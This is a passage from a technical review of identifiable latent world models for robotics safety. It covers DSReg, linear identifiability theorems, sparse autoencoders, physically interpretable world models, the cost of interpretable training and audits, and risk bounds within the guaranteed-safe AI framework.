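The proof allows one footprint to contain another, even if the two differ by a single pixel. This resolves the earlier problem of a cup latent absorbing some of the room's brightness. The absorption adds no links only if the brightness latent stays the same, but then the two latents would be correlated. A rotation has to mix both latents, which spreads the cup latent's footprint over the whole image.

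The argument therefore relies on the true latents being uncorrelated. If the person tends to stand near the cup, the two positions are correlated, and no rotation of whitened latents can match the true positions, because rotated latents remain uncorrelated. In a test with correlated factors in the training data, DSReg still improved recovery. So the method can be useful when this assumption fails, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

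The condition on footprints is also hard to meet in a real scene. A footprint includes every pixel that a latent *ever* affects, so if the cup and the person can both appear anywhere in the picture, their footprints are the same and the theorem doesn't apply. The practical method may still work, because it adds up slopes one state at a time, and at any moment the cup and the person usually cover different pixels. If two latents affect the same pixels at every moment, DSReg can still recover the pair together.

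### What DSReg achieves, and what it needs

Zheng and colleagues trained encoders on rendered images and scored them before and after applying DSReg. The linear R² was the same both times.

| Images | MCC before | MCC after | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight colored parts, each with its own brightness | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.918 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.924 |
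| 3DShapes (an object in a room, six factors) | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.861 |

These are large improvements, and on the first two sets DSReg nearly matched the best rotation the researchers could find using labels. But the separate parts and lanes give each latent its own footprint, which makes those tests easier than one with a shared tabletop. 3DShapes is better evidence because other researchers designed its images.

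Recovering the variables required the images as well as the latents. When Zheng and colleagues gave standard methods such as independent component analysis only the latents from a simulated Gaussian world, the MCC was between 0.62 and 0.64. DSReg, which also uses the images, reached 0.90 on the same latents. It fell short of 1 even with exact slopes, because the rotation with the smallest sum of slopes sometimes still mixes the variables slightly.

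DSReg cannot repair a badly trained encoder. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, a linear map recovered only about half of the variation in the true latents (R² of about 0.53), and DSReg's MCC was 0.60. DSReg returns a rotation for any encoder, even one whose latents are a curved distortion of the world, so a developer has to establish linear identifiability first. The latents don't have to be Gaussian for DSReg to separate them. Klindt and colleagues expect a non-Gaussian world to produce a rotation of warped latents. If they are right, DSReg could in principle separate those latents, but each would keep its warped scale. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

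### Does ordinary training already give linear identifiability?

Some common training methods come with a linear guarantee that their developers didn't plan. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that assign an outcome y the probability

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the model's representation of the input and g(y) is a learned vector for the outcome. Ordinary classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose outcomes are the possible next tokens. A world model that converts video into discrete tokens and predicts the next one could have it too. JEPAs trained with a squared distance don't, because they predict a vector instead of probabilities.

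Suppose a model with two latents predicts whether the next second will bring a collision, a near miss or neither. The log-odds of a collision against neither and of a near miss against neither are each a different fixed weighted sum of the two latents. If a second model gives the same probabilities for every image, its latents must produce the same two log-odds. This gives two linear equations in two unknowns, so each model's latents are a linear function of the other's. With M latents, the argument needs at least M + 1 outcomes whose weight vectors point in sufficiently different directions. *All or None* (Marconato et al., 2024) later removed this diversity requirement and showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all next-token predictors with the same output distribution or in none.

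This theorem compares two models, so its result extends to the world only if the world has the same form as the models. Zhou and Klindt (2026) make that assumption explicit in *Complete or Sparse*: the log-odds of the labels are linear in the true latents. They prove that the best encoder then recovers a linear function of the true latents, as long as it has enough dimensions. But the encoder recovers only what the labels depend on. For example, if the chance of a collision depends only on the gap z₂ − z₁, the classifier needs to represent only the gap, not either position.

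The width of the encoder also matters, because an encoder with fewer dimensions than the labels depend on generally has to be nonlinear to fit them best. Zhou and Klindt tested this with labels that depended on eight directions in the latent space. Neural encoders with two, four or six outputs fitted the labels better than linear ones, while with eight or ten outputs both kinds fitted almost perfectly.

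The log-odds assumption has the same problem as the assumption of Gaussian latents. If the log-odds are linear in the cube of the person's position, the model will recover the cube, and the labels alone can't show whether the cube or the position is the "true" latent.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Roeder and colleagues' proof requires the two models to assign exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models' probabilities can be as close as you like in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between distributions, while no linear map relates their representations.

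A small version of their construction has four outcomes and two latents. One model places inputs with outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the north, east, south and west points of a circle. Another places them at north, south, east and west. A linear map from the first model's latents to the second's must send north to north to match outcome 1, so it must also send south to south. But outcome 3 is at south in the first model and east in the second, so no such map exists.

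Both models can still make almost the same predictions. If each outcome's vector points toward its own inputs and has length 10, both models give the correct outcome a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005. They differ on the unlikely outcomes. For an input with outcome 1, one model gives outcome 2 about 22,000 times the probability of outcome 3, and the other reverses the ratio. Roeder and colleagues' proof depends on these ratios, but they barely affect the training loss.

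A very low loss is weak evidence for linear identifiability when the world being modeled is nearly deterministic. Nielsen and colleagues show that if every input has only one correct label, two models can both have an arbitrarily small loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. A simulator without randomness produces this kind of data. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between the representations of trained image classifiers that performed similarly well.

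Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models, based on log-probabilities, that limits how much their representations can differ. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues found that representations approached a linear relationship with more data, larger networks and longer training. Ordinary training may therefore often come close to linear identifiability, but a developer would have to measure this for each model.

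### Natural latents and translation between two learners

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners that agree on the distribution of observations but explain it with different latents. They ask when one learner's latents must be a function of the other's, which is a weaker condition than a linear relationship.

Suppose two cameras film the table. One learner's latent *mediates* between them if, once its value is known, the image from one camera gives no further information about the image from the other. The other learner's latent is *redundant* if either image alone determines it. If both conditions hold, the redundant latent must be a function of the mediating one. Fixing the mediating latent makes the two images independent. Either image still determines the redundant latent, so the redundant latent is independent of itself, which is true only of a constant.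 The redundant latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of the mediating latent.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. If two learners each have a natural latent, each can translate the other's into its own. An engineer's concept of "the cup's position" is redundant if both cameras see the cup clearly, so any learner whose latents account for everything the cameras have in common must have encoded it. The theorem doesn't supply the translation, which may be complicated and nonlinear. It also doesn't cover a hand that only one camera can see. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result tolerates small errors in the conditions, but the learners still have to agree on the distribution of observations.

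### Sparse features and paired samples

A large model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case no rotation can give each concept its own axis. Sparse autoencoders address this by assuming that only a few concepts are active at once. Zhou and Klindt show when this assumption is enough to recover the concepts. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions and have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one can be active at a time, the activations show which one. If two can be active, the activations (2, 1) could mean two units of the first concept and one of the second, or one unit each of the first and third. Recovery is possible only if no two permitted combinations give the same activations.

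In their simulations, an unsupervised method of this kind reached an MCC of about 0.86 when one concept was active at a time, and did noticeably worse when more were active. The method therefore suits occasional events, such as the gripper touching the cup, better than positions, because the person always has a position.

Changes in position are often sparse, though. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the activation vectors of paired samples. Anything the two samples share cancels out, so the method has to separate only the concepts that vary within pairs. Moving only the cup changes both rotated latents but only one true latent, so limiting the number of changes favors the true latents.

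The paper proves that this recovers each varying concept up to order and scale. The model must already encode the concepts linearly, with at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts. For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others. Nobody has to label what changed, and a pair may change all the concepts but one. However, the proof sets the sparsity limit at the true average number of changes, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

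The main limitation, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out, is that the method can't separate concepts that always change together. For the robot, the pairs would have to include some in which the cup moves but the person doesn't, and the reverse. Two frames chosen at random would usually differ in both.

The experiments used language models. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the shift method had an MCC of 0.905 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.576 for the best standard sparse autoencoder and 0.775 for a linear probe trained with labels. Its advantage over the best standard autoencoder was smaller on four real datasets. On refusals, for example, it scored 0.623 against 0.612, while the probe scored 0.900. The probe had the highest average score on all four datasets. Paired samples are therefore most useful when labels are unavailable or the concepts are correlated.

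### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

Standard sparse autoencoders learn different features when trained with different random seeds. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to fix this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same features and activate them on the same inputs. They note that this is only a prerequisite for finding the true concepts, since every run could learn the same mixture of concepts.

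Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs can agree on the features and still explain an activation differently, as the two runs with the same three directions do in the (2, 1) example. They change the usual design in three ways. Features can be negative as well as positive, a penalty pushes features that might be confused toward right angles, and the encoder refines its output over several steps. Their theorem guarantees that two runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction is accurate for almost every input, the features are close enough to right angles, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

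They then trained pairs of autoencoders from different seeds and measured how far the sets of active features overlapped, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (vision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative features allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Plus the right-angle penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Plus the multi-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

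The full method almost solved the synthetic problem, where a true dictionary existed. On real activations, its training runs agreed with each other less than the standard version's did, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the remaining obstacle. The theorem also requires accurate reconstruction, but the errors were far too large, at roughly 15 to 24% of an activation's squared length.

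Agreement between different networks has the same limitation as evidence. Zhou and Klindt found that units that were easier to interpret tended to have closer counterparts in other networks, in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. We would expect this if the networks had recovered the same true variables, but we can't check whether they did because the true latents behind real photographs are unknown.

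### How many labels does it take to name a variable?

Even a perfectly separated latent comes without a name or units, so an engineer needs some labeled states. Identifiability determines how many.

Suppose a model has recovered 20 true latents up to an unknown invertible linear map, ẑ = Az, and an engineer wants to read the person's position from the learned latents. Any concept that is a weighted sum of the true latents is also a weighted sum of the learned ones, with 20 unknown weights. Each labeled state gives one equation, so 20 labeled states determine the weights exactly if the labels are free of noise and none of the states' latent vectors is a weighted sum of the others. If the engineer measures position from the corner of the table instead of from the average position, there is also an unknown offset, which raises the number of labeled states needed to 21.

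The resulting formula works wherever the linear relationship holds, including for a lunging person whom nobody labeled. If the engineer also records the gripper's position in the same 20 states, they can calibrate a reading of it too, then use the two readings to calculate the distance between gripper and person.

Further labels can test whether the relationship is linear, because if it is, the formula must predict the next labeled state exactly. If the labels are noisy, the engineer needs more labeled states to average out the errors. If each label has an independent error of about 2 centimeters, an ordinary regression on 200 varied states typically locates the person to within about 0.7 centimeters.

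Separating the latents further reduces the number of labels needed. If the person's position is one of the 20 learned latents up to sign and scale, two noise-free labels are usually enough to identify it. Any latent can be scaled to match one label, but normally only the right one will match both. Using only a handful of labels and one latent per factor, Zheng and colleagues found that DSReg raised the R² on images of moving objects from −0.143, which is worse than always guessing the average, to 0.899.

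If the learned latents may be any invertible distortion of the true ones, no finite number of labels is enough. For any 1,000 labeled states, there are smooth, invertible maps that leave those 1,000 latent vectors in place and move others. Applying such a map before the engineer's formula gives a new formula that fits every label equally well but gives a different position for the person in some unlabeled state. Assuming that the distortion is gentle would limit the error between labeled states, but without further structure the engineer would have to label states throughout the latent space. Covering every combination of ten values for each of the 20 latents would take 10²⁰ labeled states.

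## What each strategy costs in performance, data and compute

With linear identifiability, an engineer may need only about 20 labeled states to read the person's position from a world model with 20 latents. But constraining the latents during training could make predictions less accurate and may take more compute. The identifiability theorems may also require interventions, labels or exploration that nobody would otherwise record. These drawbacks don't always occur together, since a constraint that requires data that is hard to collect may also improve accuracy.

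### Vague labels and known equations

*Towards Physically Interpretable World Models* (Mao and Ruchkin, 2024) tests whether physical structure reduces accuracy. Its Physically Interpretable World Model (PIWM) reserves its first few latents for named quantities, such as a cart's position. The training relies on vague labels and partly known dynamics to give these latents the right meaning, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

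A vague label is an interval that contains the true value. For example, it might place a cup between 30 and 40 centimeters from the left edge of a one-meter table. PIWM turns this interval into a Gaussian centered on the midpoint, 35 centimeters, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the interval's width, or about 1.7 centimeters. An ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) pulls every latent toward the same standard Gaussian, while PIWM pulls each named latent toward the Gaussian built from its label for that frame.

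The dynamics are partly known because the developer writes down the equations of motion but leaves some constants unspecified. For a pole balanced on a cart, the unknowns are the two masses, the pole's length and the force that pushes the cart. Training estimates these constants together with the encoder and decoder.

Mao and Ruchkin used this cart-pole task and Lunar Lander, in which a controller lands a spacecraft. For each task, they recorded 40,000 sequences of 50 steps from three trained controllers. They compared PIWM with a VAE and its variant β-VAE, which predicted the next state with a recurrent network instead of equations. The baselines used the same labels and loss functions as PIWM, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of the equations.

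The table gives the average errors in reading the cart's position and the pole's angle from an image. The interval widths are percentages of each quantity's full range.

| Interval width | Position: PIWM | Position: VAE | Position: β-VAE | Angle: PIWM | Angle: VAE | Angle: β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | 0.791 | 0.564 | 0.863 | 0.060 | 0.479 | 0.404 |
| 2.5% | 0.865 | 2.051 | 3.402 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.141 |
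| 5% | 1.710 | 3.443 | 2.413 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.224 |
| 10% | 3.443 | 3.614 | 3.235 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.199 |

The equations cut both errors by more than half with 2.5% intervals but gave no advantage with 10% intervals. PIWM's error doubled each time the interval width doubled, possibly because training matches the spread of each latent to the width of its label. The gains were smaller on Lunar Lander. With 5% intervals, for example, the horizontal error was 0.170 for PIWM and 0.221 for the VAE.

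The equations also improved forecasts. PIWM predicted the cart-pole's position and angle more accurately than both baselines up to 30 steps ahead, and was clearly more accurate on Lunar Lander for about the first 20 steps. All the models reconstructed images about equally well. Structure generally improved accuracy in these tests, although the VAE located the cart better when it had exact labels.

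The cart-pole test favored PIWM because the simulator follows the kind of equations that Mao and Ruchkin wrote into the model. Nobody has comparable equations for a person reaching across a table. The experiment also used labels that the simulator generated automatically for about two million frames per task.

PIWM's estimates of both masses and the force were about five times too large. Scaling all three by the same factor leaves every acceleration unchanged, so the recordings can determine only their ratios. A verifier could use this model's accelerations but not its masses. The estimate of the pole's length was also wrong, and that error did affect predictions.

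A revised version of the study adds a simulated car and compares four ways of arranging the latents. It also measures how often each task's original controller chooses the same action when given the model's reconstructed image instead of the real one. For the best arrangement, agreement on cart-pole fell from 98.0% with exact labels to 94.0% with 10% label noise, and on Lunar Lander from 93.0% to 87.1%. The arrangement mattered about as much as label noise, since the worst one reached only 85.5% on Lunar Lander with exact labels.

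Developers can combine vague labels with other training signals. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) recommend using whatever supervision is available, including exact labels for some frames and a penalty on sudden changes in velocity, which needs no labels.

### Two analogies from language models

Language models provide measurements at a larger scale, but they are only an analogy for world models. Their developers wanted internals that people could read, and no theorem shows that those internals correspond to variables in the world.

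*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trains language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. The training procedure keeps only the largest weights after each step, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

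The sparse models' circuits were unusually easy to understand. One model closes a string with the matching quotation mark using a circuit with only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. At the same overall loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging over the text so far, so the researchers correctly predicted that it would fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on them.

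Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, but part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and the circuits built for that can't take advantage of scattered nonzero weights. The researchers don't expect the method ever to match the efficiency of dense models, and had not scaled it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

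Later work has added evidence for the benefits of weight sparsity and found an alternative that needs fewer resources. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) kept the weights dense and made the activations sparse. Inputs to certain layers of their ParityTransformer first pass through a code in which only a few features are active. The model computes each feature's direction from its index number, so it doesn't have to store a huge dictionary of directions.

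At 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as a dense model to reach about the same loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long. Together, these make training take about 8 times as long. The same calculation gives about 14 times for a version with 205 million parameters, and Mack and colleagues likewise report an overall range of 8 to 14 times. The ParityTransformer's features gave better control over the model's answers than those of sparse autoencoders, but scored lower on an automatic test of how easy they are to explain. The ParityTransformer takes much less compute to train than a weight-sparse model, but it provides a different kind of interpretability.

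The other analogy is the concept-bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from them. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a strict bottleneck lowers performance, and *CLMN* (2025) attributes the loss to information the concepts don't capture. For example, a world model restricted to the positions of the cup and the person could not predict that a tray is about to fall. Hybrid models avoid this by adding a channel for information outside the named concepts.

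Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, uses this hybrid design with more than 33,000 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in data and training method.

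Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison with smaller models, training the same architectures with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer shifts the scaling trends by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with model size. Their evidence for extrapolating this to larger models is weaker than they suggest. For one architecture, the fitted loss of an infinitely large model with unlimited data falls from 1.857 to 1.193 when they add the concept layer. An unconstrained model with unlimited size and data should do at least as well as a constrained one, so this drop is probably an artifact of the fit. They acknowledge that the concept layer takes up most of the parameters in their smallest models, which biases the fit by raising those models' losses and making the trend look steeper.

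Much of the effort behind Steerling went into its data. The developers built a system that labeled more than a trillion tokens with concepts. Human annotation on this scale would be impractical, and Li and Huai (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that it takes extensive expert labor even for smaller models. They use a language model to label the concepts and account for the uncertainty of its labels during training. *AnyBottle* (2026) matches the accuracy of an unconstrained model on six image classification datasets without manual concept labels. Similar methods could reduce the manual labeling needed for world models, although a language model's guess at a person's position would need checking against a real measurement.

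### When is identifiability free?

A developer who would use LeJEPA anyway gets the guarantee of Klindt and colleagues' theorem with no extra data or compute and no loss of performance. The same is true of the linear guarantee that Roeder and colleagues proved for ordinary classifiers and next-token predictors. Using DSReg to separate the rotated variables takes little more data or compute, and it does not have to change any prediction because a rotation can be undone exactly.

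However, the guarantee involves no loss of performance only if the developer would have chosen that training method anyway. A developer who gave up a better controller to get it would lose performance. The cart-pole test may be an example, since TD-MPC2 passed it and LeWM, which shares LeJEPA's regularizer, failed. But other differences between the two may explain the result.

Training with an objective that identifies Gaussian latents adds no cost, but the theorem behind it applies only when the latents in the data are Gaussian. Recording such data may be very expensive.

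### Data that a competent policy does not produce

The easiest recordings to collect come from robots doing their usual tasks, but competent behavior is repetitive. Klindt and colleagues recovered a simulated arm's joint angles less accurately from recordings of a trained policy than from Gaussian recordings.

Adding variation to its commands makes a robot perform worse while it is recording data. In the earlier example of a robot that rarely departs from its usual command, raising the standard deviation of its commands from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the possible growth in error on unfamiliar commands from a factor of 100 to a factor of 4. But the commands would also stray five times as far from the ones its software rates best.

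A random controller drops the pole almost immediately, so its recordings contain few examples of a balanced pole and can't replace recordings of a competent controller. If recording time is limited, the developer has to divide it between the two controllers. Suppose half goes to random exploration, and prediction error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If the exploratory half teaches the model nothing about ordinary operation, the model's error there is about 41% higher than if all the time had gone to the competent controller.

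Data is hardest to collect around people. A safety engineer wants recordings of fast movements close to a person, but a robot can't safely try those at random. Slowing the arm down makes exploration safer but leaves the fast movements out of the data. Volunteers could stand where instructed, which would provide the interventions the theorems require, but that takes a laboratory and staff.

Some of this data is worth collecting even for a developer who doesn't care what the latents mean. When Zhang and colleagues gave their models more varied commands, planning improved sharply.

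### What an audit costs

An audit doesn't change the model's predictions, so it doesn't reduce their accuracy. It needs labeled states, but usually fewer than training with labels does. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider audited each task with 100,000 states, compared with PIWM's two million. Probes take little compute to train, and simple ones can work with far fewer examples.

Rare events are harder to cover. If a model handles 300 independent lunges toward a robot arm's gripper without a mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar lunges. If someone lunged at the arm once a day, collecting 300 examples would take most of a year, so the auditor would have to stage them. Training data must also include such events, but an audit needs only enough of them to measure the failure rate.

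Sparse autoencoders take more compute. Mack and colleagues note that covering many layers means training a separate autoencoder for each, which takes substantial compute, while covering only a few may miss things. The features also change with the random seed, so a careful auditor would train several autoencoders per layer.

The largest demand may be on analysts' time. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, in models built to be readable, and they picked those circuits because they looked simple. If the time grew in proportion to a circuit's size, an equivalent circuit in an ordinary model would take about 16 days. Automated tools could reduce this time, and the researchers hope sparse circuits will make automation easier.

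An auditor also has to repeat the analysis whenever the developer retrains the model. Labeled recordings can be reused while the cameras and scenes stay the same, but the auditor has to refit the probes and work out what the new latents represent. Data with interventions can also be reused for many models. An identifiable model still needs to be checked, because no theorem can establish that its own assumptions hold. Suppose collecting data with interventions takes 100 working days, a full audit takes 15, and checking an identifiable model takes 5. If training takes the same time either way, the time saved on audits equals the time spent collecting data after ten models.

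### Would careful developers fall behind?

Suppose two companies have the same budget, and one trains identifiable models, which take eight times as much compute to reach a given level of ability. If both budgets grow fourfold each year, that company reaches the level a year and a half after its competitor. At a hundred times the compute, it is more than three years behind. If customers can't see the difference in safety, they will buy the more capable product, and investors will fund the company that makes it. Even developers who would prefer identifiable models may then decide not to build them.

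The argument is strongest for general-purpose models trained at the limit of a company's budget. Gao and colleagues accept that weight-sparse models will probably never match the abilities of the best dense ones. Their disadvantage also goes beyond the delay, because customers would pay the extra running cost with every use.

It is much weaker in narrow domains. A robot at a fixed workstation has to track a limited number of quantities, and the company selling it gains little from a model that can also write code. Mao and Ruchkin trained their models on a single type of graphics processor, for tasks with four and eight state variables. At this scale, several times the training compute may cost less than a few days of an engineer's time.

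Simulators can also make interventions easier. A short script may be enough to produce the 40 interventional datasets that one theorem requires for 20 latents. But a method that works in simulation may fail on real recordings, as contrastive causal representation learning did on the light tunnel, so a developer who relies on a simulator still has to test on the physical robot.

If physical structure improves generalization, that would offset some of the extra resources it requires. Peper and colleagues argue that it keeps a model from relying on accidental correlations and limits its predictions to physically possible states. They also expect it to let controllers learn from fewer examples. PIWM's better forecasts are consistent with this argument, but its original tests used recordings from the same controllers as its training data, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations.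 Ye and colleagues' pendulum results are better evidence, because the method that recovered each environment's properties also made the better forecasts.

A company can also keep its most capable model and train an interpretable one beside it. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second edit had a weaker effect. The method is still preliminary, but it would let a company make one important behavior interpretable without slowing down its main product.

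Competition also gives companies a reason to shorten audits. An audit comes at the end of development, when the model is otherwise ready for release, and shortening it changes nothing that customers see. Identifiable training has to start much earlier, so a company that decides late that it needs a guarantee may have to retrain the model.

The table compares the main costs. Figures from language models are analogies.

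| Cost | Identifiable or structured training | Post-hoc audit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | Mostly improved in PIWM; about 10% below better-funded peers for Steerling-8B (analogy) | None |
| Data | Interventions, varied settings or labels; exploration beyond what a competent policy records | Labeled test states, including staged rare events |
| Compute | No extra if the objective is already in use; 8–14 times for the ParityTransformer and 100–1,000 times for weight-sparse models (analogies) | Low for probes; higher for sparse autoencoders on many layers |
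| People's time | Designing experiments, writing equations, checking assumptions | About a day per simple circuit, even in a sparse model (analogy) |
| Each new model | Reuse the data, train again, run a smaller check | Reuse the labeled recordings, repeat the analysis |

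## Which kind of latent can support a safety guarantee

Whether either strategy is worth the effort depends on what the latents are for. The requirements are stricter for guaranteed-safe AI than for planning or monitoring, because a proof about the latents protects people only if the latents mean what the proof assumes.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a highly capable AI system. In one of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. This is weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without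 a failure. Conditions can also change, for example if people start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars.

They propose instead to prove that the system meets a specification with respect to a world model. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow too many outcomes rather than too few. They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it. The last column below applies these grades to the robot arm.

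| Level | World model | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carries the assumptions | A controller trained directly on recordings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A latent world model such as DreamerV3 |
| 2 | A learned generative model of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | A learned distribution over causal models of the arm, cup and person |
| 3 | Causal models that domain experts have fully audited | The same models after engineers have checked every variable and arrow |
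| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations of motion that provably allow every movement physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never sends a command above a speed limit |

Freely trained latent world models belong at Level 1. A model with identifiable latents and a learned causal graph would be a candidate for Level 2. Level 3 requires a human audit no matter how the developer trained the model, so the two strategies are complementary at that level.

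Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. A logical rule that uses a probe to measure the distance to a person fits Level 4, where neural networks link human concepts to physical states. Verifiers are rated from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 9 the verifier provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at Level 10 people can also read and check the proof.

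### From a proof in the model to risk in the world

Suppose the verifier has correctly proved that the gripper stays at least half a meter from the person. The software evaluates this rule from the learned latents. Three steps connect the proof to the real risk.

1. **Risk in the model.** The verifier proves that a job simulated in the world model breaks the latent version of the rule with probability at most p.
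2. **Transition error.** Real jobs don't unfold exactly as the model predicts. If we encoded the images from real jobs, the latents would break the rule with probability at most p + t, where t is the transition error over a whole job.
3. **Predicate mismatch.** A real job can break the real rule only if the latents also show a violation or the latents show a safe distance at a moment when the real distance is unsafe. Let m be the probability that such a misreading happens during a job.

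The chance that at least one of two things happens is no more than the sum of their chances, so

real risk ≤ p + t + m.

False alarms don't appear in this sum. They make the robot stop needlessly, which costs performance but not safety.

The risk from transition errors grows with the length of the job. Dalrymple and colleagues bound this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step and the policy is provably safe in the model, the real system is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, a one-minute job has 600 steps. With ε = 0.0001, the bound allows up to a 5.8% chance of harm even if the proof is flawless. Lowering that limit to one in a million per job would require an ε of about 1.7 in a billion.

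The formula has no term for predicate mismatch. This omission is reasonable when people have written the model and agreed on what its variables mean, but a formula for learned latents needs the term.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people by a set of possible behaviors instead of a single forecast, which can shrink the transition error because the model predicts less. For example, an engineer might assume only that a person moves at up to 2 meters per second. If the arm needs one second to stop, it must begin stopping when the person is 2.5 meters away. This is cautious, but it replaces a learned prediction with an assumption that anyone can examine. The model also needs a variable for the person's position, because an engineer can't write a limit on the person's speed without one.

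The sum also relies on the half-meter rule without testing it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification meets people's needs. Better latents can help with verification, but they can't show that half a meter is enough.

### Different states with the same latents

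A low transition error does not imply a low mismatch. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a two-variable system whose latent model has no transition error. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, which grows exponentially by itself and never affects x₁. Safety depends on both variables, for example through the safety margin 1 − x₁ − x₂.

Suppose x₁ is held at zero. If x₂ starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the margin stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, the margin falls to zero after 4.6 seconds. The latents and commands are identical in both cases, so a monitor that receives only these can't distinguish the two. The hidden variable x₂ might be heat building up inside a motor, which the camera can't detect.

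This impossibility needs three conditions together: the variable leaves no trace in the latents, it is unstable, and the harm it can do has no limit. If the hidden variable dies away, or if its effect on safety levels off, a guarantee is possible with an extra margin. Mootz and colleagues derive the size of that margin. Let s be the true safety margin and b the margin calculated from the latents, called a barrier. Under their conditions,

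s ≥ b − D ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latents, L is how steeply the barrier changes, and α is how fast the controller lets the barrier fall. D is the "fiber defect", or how much true safety can drop among states with the same latents, and D̄ is its worst value. If the model error takes away 10 centimeters and the fiber defect takes away 20, a controller that aims for 50 centimeters guarantees only 20. The engineer has to build margins for both into the barrier and then check that the controller can still enforce it.

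In cart-pole tests with learned encoders, the fiber defect indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the model error did not. An audit that only compares rollouts would miss the fiber defect.

Every row of the ladder of identifiability, even the weakest, removes the fiber defect, because no two states share the same latents if the learned latents are an invertible function of the true ones. But the bound also requires that the barrier never overstate safety at a reference state. To ensure this, the designer has to know what the latents mean, and the rows differ in how well they determine that.

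### What a rule can refer to at each level of recovery

If the latents are an arbitrary invertible distortion of the world, the half-meter rule still corresponds to a region of latent space, but that region can have any shape, and no finite set of labels can determine it without further assumptions.

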